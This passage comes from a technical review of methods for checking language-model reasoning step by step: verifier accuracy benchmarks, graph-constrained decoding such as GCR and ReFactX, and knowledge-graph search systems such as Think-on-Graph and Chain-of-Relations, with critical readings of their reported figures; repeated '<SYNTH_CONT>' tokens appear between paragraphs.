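Zhan and colleagues also looked for signs that early errors cause later ones, which would favour step-wise checking. They tested whether one unsupported claim logically implied another, and whether the agent planned an action based on an unsupported claim. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to others came in the first third of the run. In the Salesforce agent, more than 40% of errors came in the last third.

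Only part of the researchers' evidence supports the "domino effect" they describe. Across the five agents whose plans were visible, 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier unsupported claim. A link between two false claims also may not mean that one caused the other, since both can come from misunderstanding the same document. Wang and colleagues found that the first error in a failed run often came near the beginning, where it could affect everything that followed, but also often near the end, where checking the finished answer might catch it just as well as checking each step.

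## How accurately verifiers find unsupported steps

Checking steps early helps only if the verifier recognises the unsupported ones. Most verifiers split the model's text into claims, work out which people and things each claim refers to, find the relevant evidence, and decide whether it supports the claim. A mistake at any stage can lead the verifier to accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one.

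### How each stage can fail

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the part that is wrong. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedSNIP* that if a system splits "A because B" into two claims, both may be plausible even though the link between them is false. Splitting too little also causes errors. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe in *VeriTrail* a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, when the evidence covered only the member states. The verifier, a language model, mentioned this in its reasoning but still accepted the whole claim.

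Verifiers can make mistakes when they can't match a name to an entry in the knowledge source. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares triples from generated text with Wikidata, an open knowledge graph of about 115 million items. After inspecting the system's mistakes, Haskins and Adams suspect that it often rejects accurate statements because it can't find obscure people or things in Wikidata.

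A verifier can find the right sentence but leave out the context that explains it. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a claim stated that Nike's apparel units had declined in North America. The verifier found the line about the decline but left out a heading several lines earlier that named the region, so it rejected a correct claim. Showing the model longer stretches of text keeps more context together, but it can also make the model overlook evidence. When given 320 sentences at a time instead of 40, the model wrongly rejected 26% of the supported claims about news articles, up from 19%.

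The verdict can be wrong even with the right evidence. The same verifier accepted that a character in a novel was eager to see "her husband Harry", although the evidence did not say that Harry was her husband. It also accepted that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants", which is true but was not supported by the documents, because it relied on the model's background knowledge that Alphabet and Oracle are large companies.

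Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, estimated how often unsupported steps are false. They built REVEAL, an early benchmark for verifiers, from 1,002 chains of thought by three older language models. Human annotators compared each of 1,979 factual steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and found no support for 39% of them. The researchers then examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of the 21, the paragraphs were relevant, but confirming the step took extra knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.

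The sample was small, and a quarter of it came from estimation questions that Wikipedia can rarely answer. Still, it suggests that a verifier with a poor search engine may reject many true steps, even if it judges each paragraph accurately.

### Judging steps against a given passage

REVEAL also tests the verdict on its own by giving verifiers both the step and a paragraph. Jacovi and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that the most common label does not dominate. When verifiers only had to decide whether the paragraph fully supported the step, the best was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It scored 88.4, while PaLM 2-L, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 85.9.

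Distinguishing a contradiction from a lack of information was harder. The T5 model's score fell to 55.0 and PaLM 2-L's to 70.7. On judging whether a step followed logically from earlier ones, T5 scored 47.3 and PaLM 2-L scored 77.6. A verifier that matches facts well may therefore be of little use for checking whether one step follows from another.

Models on the benchmark also found errors better when they checked each step separately. PaLM 2-L scored 61.9 when Jacovi and colleagues asked it for a single verdict on a whole chain, and 76.4 when they combined its verdicts on the separate steps. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9, and the other two models improved as well. The chains were already complete, so this comparison doesn't show whether checking during generation prevents errors.

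Disagreement among human annotators limits how precisely anyone can measure verifiers' accuracy. The researchers set aside 18% of the chains because each had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label.

### GraphRail's comparison of triples

In GraphRail, Jeon and colleagues use a language model only to extract triples from the question, documents and reasoning. Fixed rules then compare the triples to reach a verdict. The question's triples contain placeholders for unknown answers, so "Where was JaMarcus Russell born?" would become (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, unknown).

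For each triple from the question, GraphRail picks out the three document triples closest in meaning. It then compares each known part separately and scores a candidate by its weakest match. GraphRail accepts the best candidate only if it scores at least 0.60. Suppose a document contains (JaMarcus Russell, drafted by, Oakland Raiders). The names might score 1.0 but the relations only 0.3. Their average of 0.65 would pass, but the weakest-match rule rejects the candidate. Because the extracting model sometimes swaps the two entities, GraphRail compares names in both positions.

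The system repeats this procedure with the triples from the reasoning. It then gives each part of the question one of six labels. The table illustrates these labels with Russell's birthplace.

| Label | Retrieved documents | Agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Mobile | Tampa |
| Unsupported | no birthplace | Tampa |
| Grounded | Mobile | Mobile |
| Unused | Mobile | does not address his birthplace |
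| Open | no birthplace | addresses his birthplace but names no city |
| Missing | no birthplace | does not address his birthplace |

An agent should respond differently depending on the label, searching again if evidence is missing but rereading its documents if it has not used the evidence it found. GraphRail can give agents this feedback while they work, which improved accuracy for some agents and reduced it for others.

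GraphRail also checks other definite claims in the reasoning against the documents. When it audits a finished run, it compares each claim only with documents that the agent had retrieved before making it, so a lucky guess does not count as grounded if the agent finds evidence for it later. It flags the run if any claim is unsupported or conflicts with the documents, or if evidence for part of the question is still missing at the end.

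### High recall from flagging nearly everything

Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with human labels for 500 runs per question set. Recall here is the share of faulty runs, not faulty steps, that GraphRail flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that were faulty. The table shows the results for the search agent Search-R1, in percent. The columns for sound runs are calculated from recall, precision and the number of runs the human evaluators found free of errors.

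| Verifier | HotpotQA: recall | HotpotQA: precision | HotpotQA: sound runs flagged | MuSiQue: recall | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4B) | 96.0 | 58.1 | 84 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 90 |
| IBM Granite (8B) | 63.1 | 73.9 | 27 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.2 | 82.8 | 14 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 19 |
| Flagging every run | 100 | 54.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 100 |

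GraphRail misses very few faulty runs because it flags almost all runs. On MuSiQue, it flagged 28 of the 31 sound runs. Its precision was 94.3%, barely above the 93.8% it would have reached by flagging every run. On HotpotQA, where nearly half the runs were sound, it flagged 190 of the 226 sound runs.

The researchers' preferred measure, F6, hides this problem because it weights recall 36 times as heavily as precision. They favor recall because, they argue, a missed error can spread to later steps. GraphRail has the highest F6 of the tested verifiers for all three agents and all three question sets. But flagging every Search-R1 run would give an F6 of 97.8 on HotpotQA and 99.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 94.3 and 98.4 for GraphRail's 4-billion-parameter version.

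GPT-4.1-mini has the opposite weakness. Its flags are usually right, but it missed around 40% of the faulty runs by Search-R1 and 53% to 68% of those by the other two agents, ReSearch and ReAct.

GraphRail shows the triples behind each flag, so a person can see why it was raised. Its results also vary little when the extracting model's output is partly random. At the highest randomness setting, the standard deviation of its recall across five repetitions was below one percentage point, compared with eight points for Self-RAG, a model trained to assess retrieved evidence.

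All these scores describe whole runs. A faulty run counts as correctly flagged even if GraphRail rejects the wrong claim, and a single false alarm is enough to flag a sound run. A verifier that wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims would flag about 80% of sound runs with 15 claims each. GraphRail could therefore wrongly reject single claims much less often than the table suggests, but calculating how many errors remain after step-wise checking requires the rates for single steps.

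KEA Explain shows the same pattern for single sentences. Haskins and Adams tested it on 1,908 sentences by GPT-3, of which 73% were inaccurate. The system flagged 98.4% of the inaccurate sentences, but only 73.4% of all the sentences it flagged were inaccurate, barely above the 73% it would get by flagging every sentence. These figures imply that it also flagged about 96% of the accurate sentences. AlignScore, a trained model that compares two texts directly, found nearly as many inaccurate sentences, and 80.9% of the sentences it flagged were inaccurate.

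### Step-level results in medicine

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake for single steps. For each of 6,500 medical questions, they paired a correct chain of reasoning with a version in which language models had inserted errors. Physicians reviewed the changes.

The verifiers labeled every step as correct or wrong without supporting documents. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model detects medical mistakes using its own knowledge rather than by comparing each step with a source. The table gives results for the faulty chains, in percent.

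| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this task | 75.7 | 95.2 |

QwQ-32B's recall of 86% is of little use because it also rejects most correct steps, while Meditron3-8B accepts almost everything. If a third of a model's proposed steps were invalid, the formula given earlier implies that about 31% of the steps accepted by QwQ-32B would still be invalid, compared with 32% for Meditron3-8B and about 11% for the trained model.

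Larger general-purpose models did better, even without special training. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.0% of wrong steps and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 82.5%. The benchmark's main score averages F1 for wrong and correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7, and the trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 86.6.

That comparison favours the trained model, because the same procedure produced the errors in its training and test data. The model was also poor at finding errors in some other material. Without further training, it found only 24.7% of the errors in PRMBench, a set of mostly mathematical reasoning.

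Some types of error were much harder to detect than others. The trained model flagged 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 67.2% of those in which the researchers had replaced a medical fact with a false one. It caught 68.8% of the errors involving a missing safety check and 53.4% of those involving a missing prerequisite, such as a finding that a later conclusion depends on. A knowledge source might help with the false facts, but it would probably help less with the omissions, because a verifier that looks up each written claim can't look up one that the reasoning has left out.

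### How much text to check at once

Many fact-checking systems split text into the smallest claims that can stand alone. Iqbal and colleagues tested whether larger units work better for medical answers. A doctor may need both a laboratory value and its normal range to judge an interpretation, and splitting them can make both claims less useful to the verifier.

Physicians had labeled 5,755 small claims in 276 answers as true or false. Annotators grouped related claims into 2,524 snippets. Six language models then judged the claims and the snippets without retrieved evidence. The scores are F1 for detecting false claims and snippets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

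| Verifier | Small claims | Snippets grouped by people | Snippets grouped automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

All six models scored higher on snippets that people had grouped than on small claims, although the improvement was statistically significant only for the four strongest. With automatic grouping, GPT-5.4 still did better than on small claims, but four of the six models did worse. Larger units seem to help only when the grouping is good or the verifier is strong enough to work with poor grouping.

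Some of the improvement came from clearer wording, because the annotators had also rewritten each snippet to make sense on its own. To separate the two effects, Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the small claims the same way without grouping them. Rewording accounted for only 26% of the improvement for snippets that combined related claims, so grouping appears to have mattered more. The benefit of grouping also depends on answer length. With automatic grouping, GPT-5.4 gained nothing on a set of health claims that were nearly all single sentences.

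Grouping facts also carries a risk, because a false claim is easier to miss among several true ones, so the annotators kept unrelated facts separate. A similar compromise may suit step-wise verification. SAFE's rule of one triple per step makes facts easy to look up, but when a conclusion depends on several facts together, the verifier also needs to judge whether those facts support it.

The verdict can also depend on context outside the answer. For 4.9% of the snippets, the annotators gave different labels depending on whether they considered the specific patient. Advice can be sound in general but wrong for someone with a certain condition, and a verifier given only the advice cannot detect that error.

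Even the best scores in this test were low. When GPT-5.4 judged nearly every snippet, letting it search the web and medical abstracts raised its score only from 0.491 to 0.497. When it could decline to judge, its score rose to 0.552 at a strict confidence threshold, but it judged only 61% of the snippets.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's figures

VeriTrail, a research method from Microsoft Research, checks text that a language model has produced in several stages, for example by summarising chapters and then combining the summaries. It starts from a claim in the final text, looks for support in the summaries used to produce that text, and works back towards the original documents. It stops early if a claim fails a set number of checks in a row. The figures below are Microsoft's own and do not describe the error rate of a product in use.

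Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail with GPT-4o on 734 human-labeled claims from book summaries and 560 from answers about news articles. The results are percentages and leave out the few claims that VeriTrail found inconclusive.

| VeriTrail stops after | Material | Unsupported claims flagged | Flagged claims that were unsupported | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | Books | 86.5 | 44.1 | 17.2 |
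| One failed check | News | 89.8 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
| Three failed checks in a row | Books | 70.8 | 75.6 | 3.6 |
| Three failed checks in a row | News | 55.9 | 84.5 | 3.3 |

The stricter setting could suit a system that can retry a rejected step with little computation, but it would suit human reviewers less well because more than half of the flagged claims about books were actually supported.

Giving a model the source material directly worked much worse than VeriTrail. GPT-4.1 mini received each whole book, or as many of the news articles as would fit, and found only 17.7% of the unsupported claims about books and 29.1% of those about news. Replacing VeriTrail's method of selecting evidence with a standard similarity search lowered its overall scores on both sets, so much of its advantage seems to come from finding the right sentences.

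Amazon sells a verifier called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that it uses formal logic to compare a model's output with policies that the customer defines. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's best-case figure, and it can't be compared with the recall figures above because it doesn't give the share of wrong responses that the checks catch. Experts quoted in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* cautioned that the tool would not prevent every hallucination.

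Formal logic can prove that a conclusion follows from a set of rules, but reasoning in ordinary language first has to be translated into logic. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a language model explained the causes of software bugs, and people judged 88 of its 100 explanations valid. After one attempt at translating them into logic, a formal verifier could prove only 18 of the 88. The researchers traced the problem to inconsistencies in the language model's translations.

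## Preventing unsupported steps by restricting what the model can write

A verifier has to interpret a sentence after the model has written it, and many of the mistakes described above happen during that interpretation. Constrained decoding avoids this by checking each token against the paths in a graph before the model can write it. Luo and colleagues presented one version, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

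### How GCR uses a prefix tree

GCR uses a search program to collect every path of up to two hops that starts at an entity named in the question. The program writes each path out as text, splits the text into tokens and stores the token sequences in a prefix tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a branch. For example, all paths that start with "Niall Ferguson" and the relation "children" share one branch, which then splits into a branch for each child the graph lists.

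A language model then writes a path one token at a time. At each point, the program looks up what the model has written so far and sets the probability of every token that would leave the tree to zero. If q is the question and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the path, the path's score is the product, over all its tokens, of

P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

P is the model's own probability for the token. C is 1 if at least one path in the tree begins with w₁ … wᵢ, and 0 otherwise. If C is 0 for any token, the whole product is 0, which rules out any path that leaves the tree.

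Luo and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. Without the constraint, the model went from Ferguson through "children" to Mabel Rose Ferguson, and from her through "parents" to Alyssa Mastromonaco, the wrong answer. With the constraint, the model could still choose "children", but then it could only name a child listed in the graph. It chose Thomas Ferguson, followed "parents" to Ayaan Hirsi Ali, and correctly gave her as the answer.

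Once a path is complete, GCR lifts the constraint and the model writes a provisional answer. GCR does this for ten paths at once using beam search, which keeps the ten most probable unfinished paths as it runs. A general-purpose model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) then reads the ten paths and their provisional answers and gives the final answer.

A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters writes the paths. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 210,000 examples, each consisting of a question, its answer and a shortest path between them in Freebase.

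### The same model with and without the constraint

The ablation described earlier is the clearest test of how the constraint affects grounding, because it compares the same fine-tuned model with and without it. Removing the constraint cut the faithful reasoning ratio on CWQ from 100% to 48.1%.

The model in GCR could only write paths from the graph, so the 100%, which GCR also reached on WebQSP, is not really an experimental finding. The 48.1% is more informative because it shows that a model trained on many thousands of real graph paths still included links that weren't in the graph in more than half of the paths behind its correct answers.

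Both figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. With the constraint, the paths behind wrong answers also exist in the graph, so a valid path doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Without the constraint, the share of wrong answers that have valid paths is unknown. If it is below 48.1%, the constraint improves grounding across all questions by more than the published comparison suggests.

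The full system was more accurate than the earlier methods that Luo and colleagues list. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| System | WebQSP: hit | WebQSP: F1 | CWQ: hit | CWQ: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GNN-RAG+RA | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

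GNN-RAG+RA combines RoG's retrieved paths with those found by a graph neural network. GCR scores clearly higher than GNN-RAG+RA for hits on CWQ but only slightly higher for F1, which also accounts for missing and extra answers. The systems use different language models, so the constraint can't explain every difference. All the scores come from models available in 2024, and newer models would probably do better both with and without a graph.

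### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues describe GCR as having "zero hallucination", which they define as every generated path being fully grounded in the knowledge graph. The constraint guarantees this for the paths, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* that it does not apply to the provisional answers or the stage that combines them. The final model can misread a path or ignore all ten and answer from memory.

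GCR's accuracy also depends heavily on its final model, which the constraint does not cover. When Luo and colleagues removed that model and used the provisional answers directly, precision on CWQ fell from 61% to 33%, while recall fell only from 67% to 64%. On average, about two thirds of the provisional answers were wrong, even though every path behind them existed in the graph.

A valid path can also lead to a correct answer without proving it, as in the earlier example of Alice and Charlie. Ferguson's path shows that Hirsi Ali is a parent of one of his children, but not that she is his wife. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate the logic of GCR's paths from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. A 4 means that a path is mostly coherent but has minor assumptions or weak steps.

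*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives a more striking example, a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The proper path has three hops, from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild St. Husik, and then to "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so a model can reach the correct answer in a single hop from him. That path exists in the graph, so it would count as a success under the faithful reasoning ratio, although it doesn't include the grandchild.

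GCR's training may encourage such shortcuts because it uses shortest paths as examples. On the questions that Cattaneo and colleagues generated, the shortest paths often differed from the facts needed to answer. For questions requiring four hops, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths were necessary. Three other systems were about three to six percentage points more accurate when trained on the necessary facts instead of the shortest paths. The researchers did not run this comparison for GCR.

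### Choosing among valid paths

Restricting a model to valid paths does not ensure that it chooses useful ones. Luo and colleagues tested this on WebQSP by replacing the fine-tuned model with ordinary Llama 3.1 models and keeping ChatGPT as the final model. The hit rate was 28% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 39% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised these figures to 33% and 41%.

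ChatGPT alone had a hit rate of 59% on the same question set. Valid but badly chosen paths therefore seem to have made its answers worse, probably because it relied on them instead of its own knowledge. After fine-tuning, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 87%. Most of GCR's accuracy thus comes from learning which paths to choose rather than from the constraint alone.

Ordinary models may choose badly partly because GCR does not show them the graph. The prompt contains only the question and its entities, so the model has to pick a relation without knowing where it leads. *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead includes a small graph in the prompt and uses models without fine-tuning. Its results, described below, are much better, although its evaluation also left out questions whose answers were not in the graph.

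The wording of the questions may help too. Jo and Choi (2026) argue in *HiddenPathQA* that questions in WebQSP and CWQ often name the relations needed to answer them. For example, "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" nearly states its path. Their own 1,055 questions avoid this. One asks which condition Andrew could have because of his family history, and answering it means following "father" twice, then "medical condition" and "subclass of".

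Jo and Choi's method shows a model all the candidate chains of relations at once so it can compare whole chains. The method beat six systems, including FiDeLiS, by 8.8 to 17.9 percentage points. They did not test GCR, but GCR also commits to a path from left to right, so it might have similar trouble with such questions.

Cattaneo and colleagues tested GCR on 1,622 questions based on Wikidata. Every system used GPT-5-mini to give the final answer, which makes the comparison fairer than one between published scores. In the table, recall is the share of necessary triples that a system retrieved, and precision is the share of retrieved triples that were necessary. All figures are percentages.

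| System | Hit | Recall of triples | Precision of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.4 | – | – |
| GCR | 56.6 | 40.7 | 27.2 |
| RoG | 67.5 | 54.7 | 24.0 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.1 | 1.3 |

GCR did considerably better than GPT-5-mini alone but worse than RoG, the reverse of their order on WebQSP and CWQ. SubgraphRAG, which scores all the triples around the question's entities and passes the best 200 to the final model, did best even though almost all of those triples were unnecessary. A strong final model can apparently ignore irrelevant facts more easily than it can make up for missing ones.

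Part of GCR's disadvantage comes from its two-hop limit, which Cattaneo and colleagues kept because longer paths took too much computation. A question that needs three hops may have no suitable path in the tree. More generally, *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that a hop limit, or a beam that drops the right path, can make an answer unreachable even when the graph contains it. However, GCR also did worse than RoG on some questions that need only two hops.

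The constraint did help with relations that had not appeared in training, where GCR performed much better than RoG. Cattaneo and colleagues attribute this to the graph, which supplies GCR with valid relations as it writes, while RoG has to produce the relation names itself.

### Whether the constraint distorts the model's choices

Choosing one valid token at a time can change which outputs a model is most likely to produce. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a shop that doesn't stock ordinary soccer shoes. The model starts its recommendation with "soccer" 60% of the time, usually to be followed by "shoes". The shop's list only allows "gloves" after "soccer", so the model recommends soccer gloves 60% of the time. Without the restriction, the probability of that phrase was 6%, compared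 with 32% for "used soccer shoes", which the shop does stock.

Beam search can reduce this distortion. GCR's formula leaves the probabilities of valid tokens unchanged, so a search that followed it exactly and kept two unfinished phrases would end up with "soccer gloves" at 6% and "used soccer shoes" at 32%, and would choose the shoes. GCR keeps ten unfinished paths, but it can still lose the right one if ten others are more probable before the search reaches the decisive step.

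Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by sometimes rejecting a finished output. Each time the model chooses a token, their method records the share of the model's original probability that fell on valid tokens. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to the product of these shares. In the shop example, it accepts "soccer gloves" 10% of the time and "used soccer shoes" 90%, which restores the model's original preference between the two.

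They tested the correction on tasks where a model must produce the title of a suitable Wikipedia page. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, with up to four attempts before a final weighted choice.

| Task | No constraint | Prefix tree | Prefix tree with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the entity a name refers to (BLINK model) | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Finding relevant documents | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |

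The prefix tree improved both scores despite the distortion, and correcting the distortion improved them further. These models sampled their outputs at random, but Ye and colleagues report that the correction also helps with beam search.

Their mathematical analysis suggests that the bias can be worst when the model would rarely write a valid output on its own, so they recommend fine-tuning as one way to reduce it. Reduced bias may be another reason GCR works so much better with a fine-tuned model, but Luo and colleagues did not measure the bias.

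Beam search has a weakness when a question has many answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, assuming a model that judges the relevance of every document perfectly. At each step, the search ranks a branch by the total probability of everything below it, so a branch with many slightly relevant documents can outrank one with a single highly relevant document.

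They measured this on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, where the first token divides the passages into 256 branches. For the largest set of test questions, the top-ranked branch contained a relevant passage 90.5% of the time. But keeping the 50 top-ranked branches preserved only 67.5% of those that contained relevant passages. Beam search may therefore be good at finding one answer but miss many of the others.

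GCR's results are consistent with this. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of paths from 1 to 20, hit rate and recall rose, which suggests that smaller beams had dropped some useful paths. F1 was highest with ten paths because further paths also added wrong answers.

A constraint can also be wrong for the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints help small models more than large ones when they match the desired output, but harm small models most when they don't. Mismatched constraints led small models to run out of time or tokens. The study tested programming tasks, but a graph that lacks the right path creates a similar mismatch.

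### Restricting one fact at a time

Later systems combine constrained facts with free text. In Decoding on Graphs, the model writes one triple under the constraint, comments on it freely, and then writes another triple or answers. Each triple must exist in the graph and include an entity from the question or from an earlier triple. After each triple, the program adds the neighbouring facts to the prefix tree.

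Li and colleagues compared this with a version that was given the same graph but wrote its triples without the constraint. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the constraint raised the share of questions answered correctly from 92.2% to 92.7% on WebQSP and from 80.0% to 84.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gain was larger on 2WikiMultihopQA, where every question needs more than one hop. In this version of WebQSP, the shortest path to the answer was a single hop for 98% of questions, so there were fewer errors for the constraint to prevent.

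Li and colleagues also warn that a valid but irrelevant triple can cause errors in later steps. They reduce this risk by following several chains of triples at once and keeping the most probable ones.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a prefix tree of 800 million Wikidata facts, so there is no need to collect a separate graph for each question. The model writes a command to retrieve a fact, and the constraint then applies until the fact is complete. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model finds no supporting facts.

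The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, in percent. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, while precision counts only the questions the model answered. Mintaka is a set of questions that crowd workers wrote.

| Question set | Accuracy without facts | Accuracy with ReFactX | Precision without facts | Precision with ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 82.0 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 |
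| WebQSP | 80.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 56.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 93.6 |

ReFactX made the answers more reliable on all three sets, but it answered fewer questions correctly on Mintaka and WebQSP. Judging from these figures, it left about 39% of Mintaka questions and 25% of WebQSP questions unanswered, compared with about 2% for the same model without facts. The model could already answer many of those questions correctly, so requiring it to find support lost more correct answers than it added. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model could answer fewer questions on its own, both accuracy and precision rose by more than 20 points.

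Each sample had only 200 questions, and the judge was the same Llama model, so small differences may not be meaningful. ReFactX had particular difficulty with questions that require counting or comparing many facts, such as which ice hockey team has won the most Stanley Cups. The constraint ensures that each fact the model writes is in Wikidata, but it doesn't indicate when the model has listed all the facts it needs.

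## Experiments that check steps while searching a knowledge graph

Constrained decoding controls which facts a model can write. In another approach, a program fetches links from the graph and a language model chooses which ones to follow. Every fetched link exists in the graph, so the model instead judges whether a link is relevant, whether a conclusion follows from the path, and whether the search has found enough to answer.

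### Think-on-Graph

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later systems use as a baseline. A model first identifies the entities named in the question. A program looks up every relation attached to those entities, and the model keeps the three that seem most relevant. The program then finds the entities at the other end of these relations, and the model again keeps three. After each hop, the model judges whether the paths collected so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the search continues, up to a limit of three hops.

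One of the paper's examples concerns the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. On the first hop, the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The graph has no "majority party" relation, but the search finds that Anthony Albanese is Australia's prime minister. The model supplies Albanese's party from its own memory. The answer is correct, but the graph doesn't support the last step. A sufficiency check can allow this, because a model that already knows the party may judge the path sufficient.

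If Think-on-Graph's search reaches its limit without finding enough information, the model answers entirely from memory. An answer can therefore rest fully, partly or not at all on the graph.

With ChatGPT, Think-on-Graph reached 76.2% accuracy on WebQSP, compared with 62.2% for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. On CWQ, it reached between 57% and 59%, depending on the version, compared with 38.8% for chain-of-thought. The comparison can't show whether checking steps caused the improvement, because chain-of-thought reasoning had no access to the graph.

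A version that needs less computation lets the model choose relations but picks entities at random, which gives some indication of how much the model's choices matter. With ChatGPT, this made almost no difference on WebQSP but lowered accuracy on GrailQA from 68.7% to 56.4%. With Llama 2 70B, the random version scored higher than the original, by about four points on CWQ and five on WebQSP. The two versions also show the model different sets of paths when it judges whether it has enough information to answer, so random selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, a weaker model's judgement at each step does not always improve the search.

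### How often the answers come from the graph

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Chain-of-Relations*, measured how often such systems answer from the graph instead of from memory. Their KG-grounded rate is the share of questions for which a system builds a complete path in the graph and takes its answer from the entities at the end of that path. Using GPT-4.1-mini for every system, they compared Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph (which divides a question into parts and can correct its own path) and their own system, Chain-of-Relations. The figures are percentages of all questions.

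| System | WebQSP: hit | WebQSP: grounded | CWQ: hit | CWQ: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 61.2 | – | 39.4 | – |
| Think-on-Graph | 75.1 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 77.4 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 83.8 | 91.6 | 60.3 | 77.0 |

On CWQ, Think-on-Graph answered 47.3% of questions correctly, but only 30.3% of its answers came from the graph. It must therefore have answered at least 17% of the questions correctly without a complete graph path, which is more than a third of its correct answers. On WebQSP, the share is at least 24%. Published accuracy figures for Think-on-Graph include many answers that did not come from the graph.

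Chain-of-Relations shows the opposite pattern. It took 77% of its CWQ answers from the graph, but only 60.3% of all its answers were correct. So more than a fifth of the graph-based answers must have been wrong, at least under Liu and colleagues' strict matching, which did not accept alternative names.

Early pruning is one reason why Think-on-Graph often fails to find a path. When asked which directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar, a system that keeps three entities per hop has to discard 94 of the 97 winners before it looks up any directors. Some Freebase entities also have only a code, such as m.0f4vbz, instead of a readable name. A model can't identify this code as Adrien Brody, so it may drop a useful path.

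Chain-of-Relations avoids both problems by postponing the choice of entities. It first builds a chain of relations, in this case from the award to its winners and from the winners to the directors they worked with. After each relation, the model decides whether the chain is complete, needs another relation or has gone wrong, in which case the system returns to an earlier alternative. The program fetches all the directors only after the chain is finished, and the model then removes those who don't meet the question's other conditions, such as being American.

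Removing the option to go back lowered the hit rate on CWQ from 60.3% to 57.2%. Removing the final filtering stage lowered it to 48.2%. This suggests that some conditions are better checked at the end than at each hop. However, the system without that stage may have had no filter at all, so the experiment does not directly compare early and late checks.

The model also applies the final conditions from its own knowledge. For example, it may decide from memory that a director is American. The KG-grounded rate still counts the answer as grounded, because it measures whether the answer came from a set of entities in the graph, not whether the graph supports every step that led to it.

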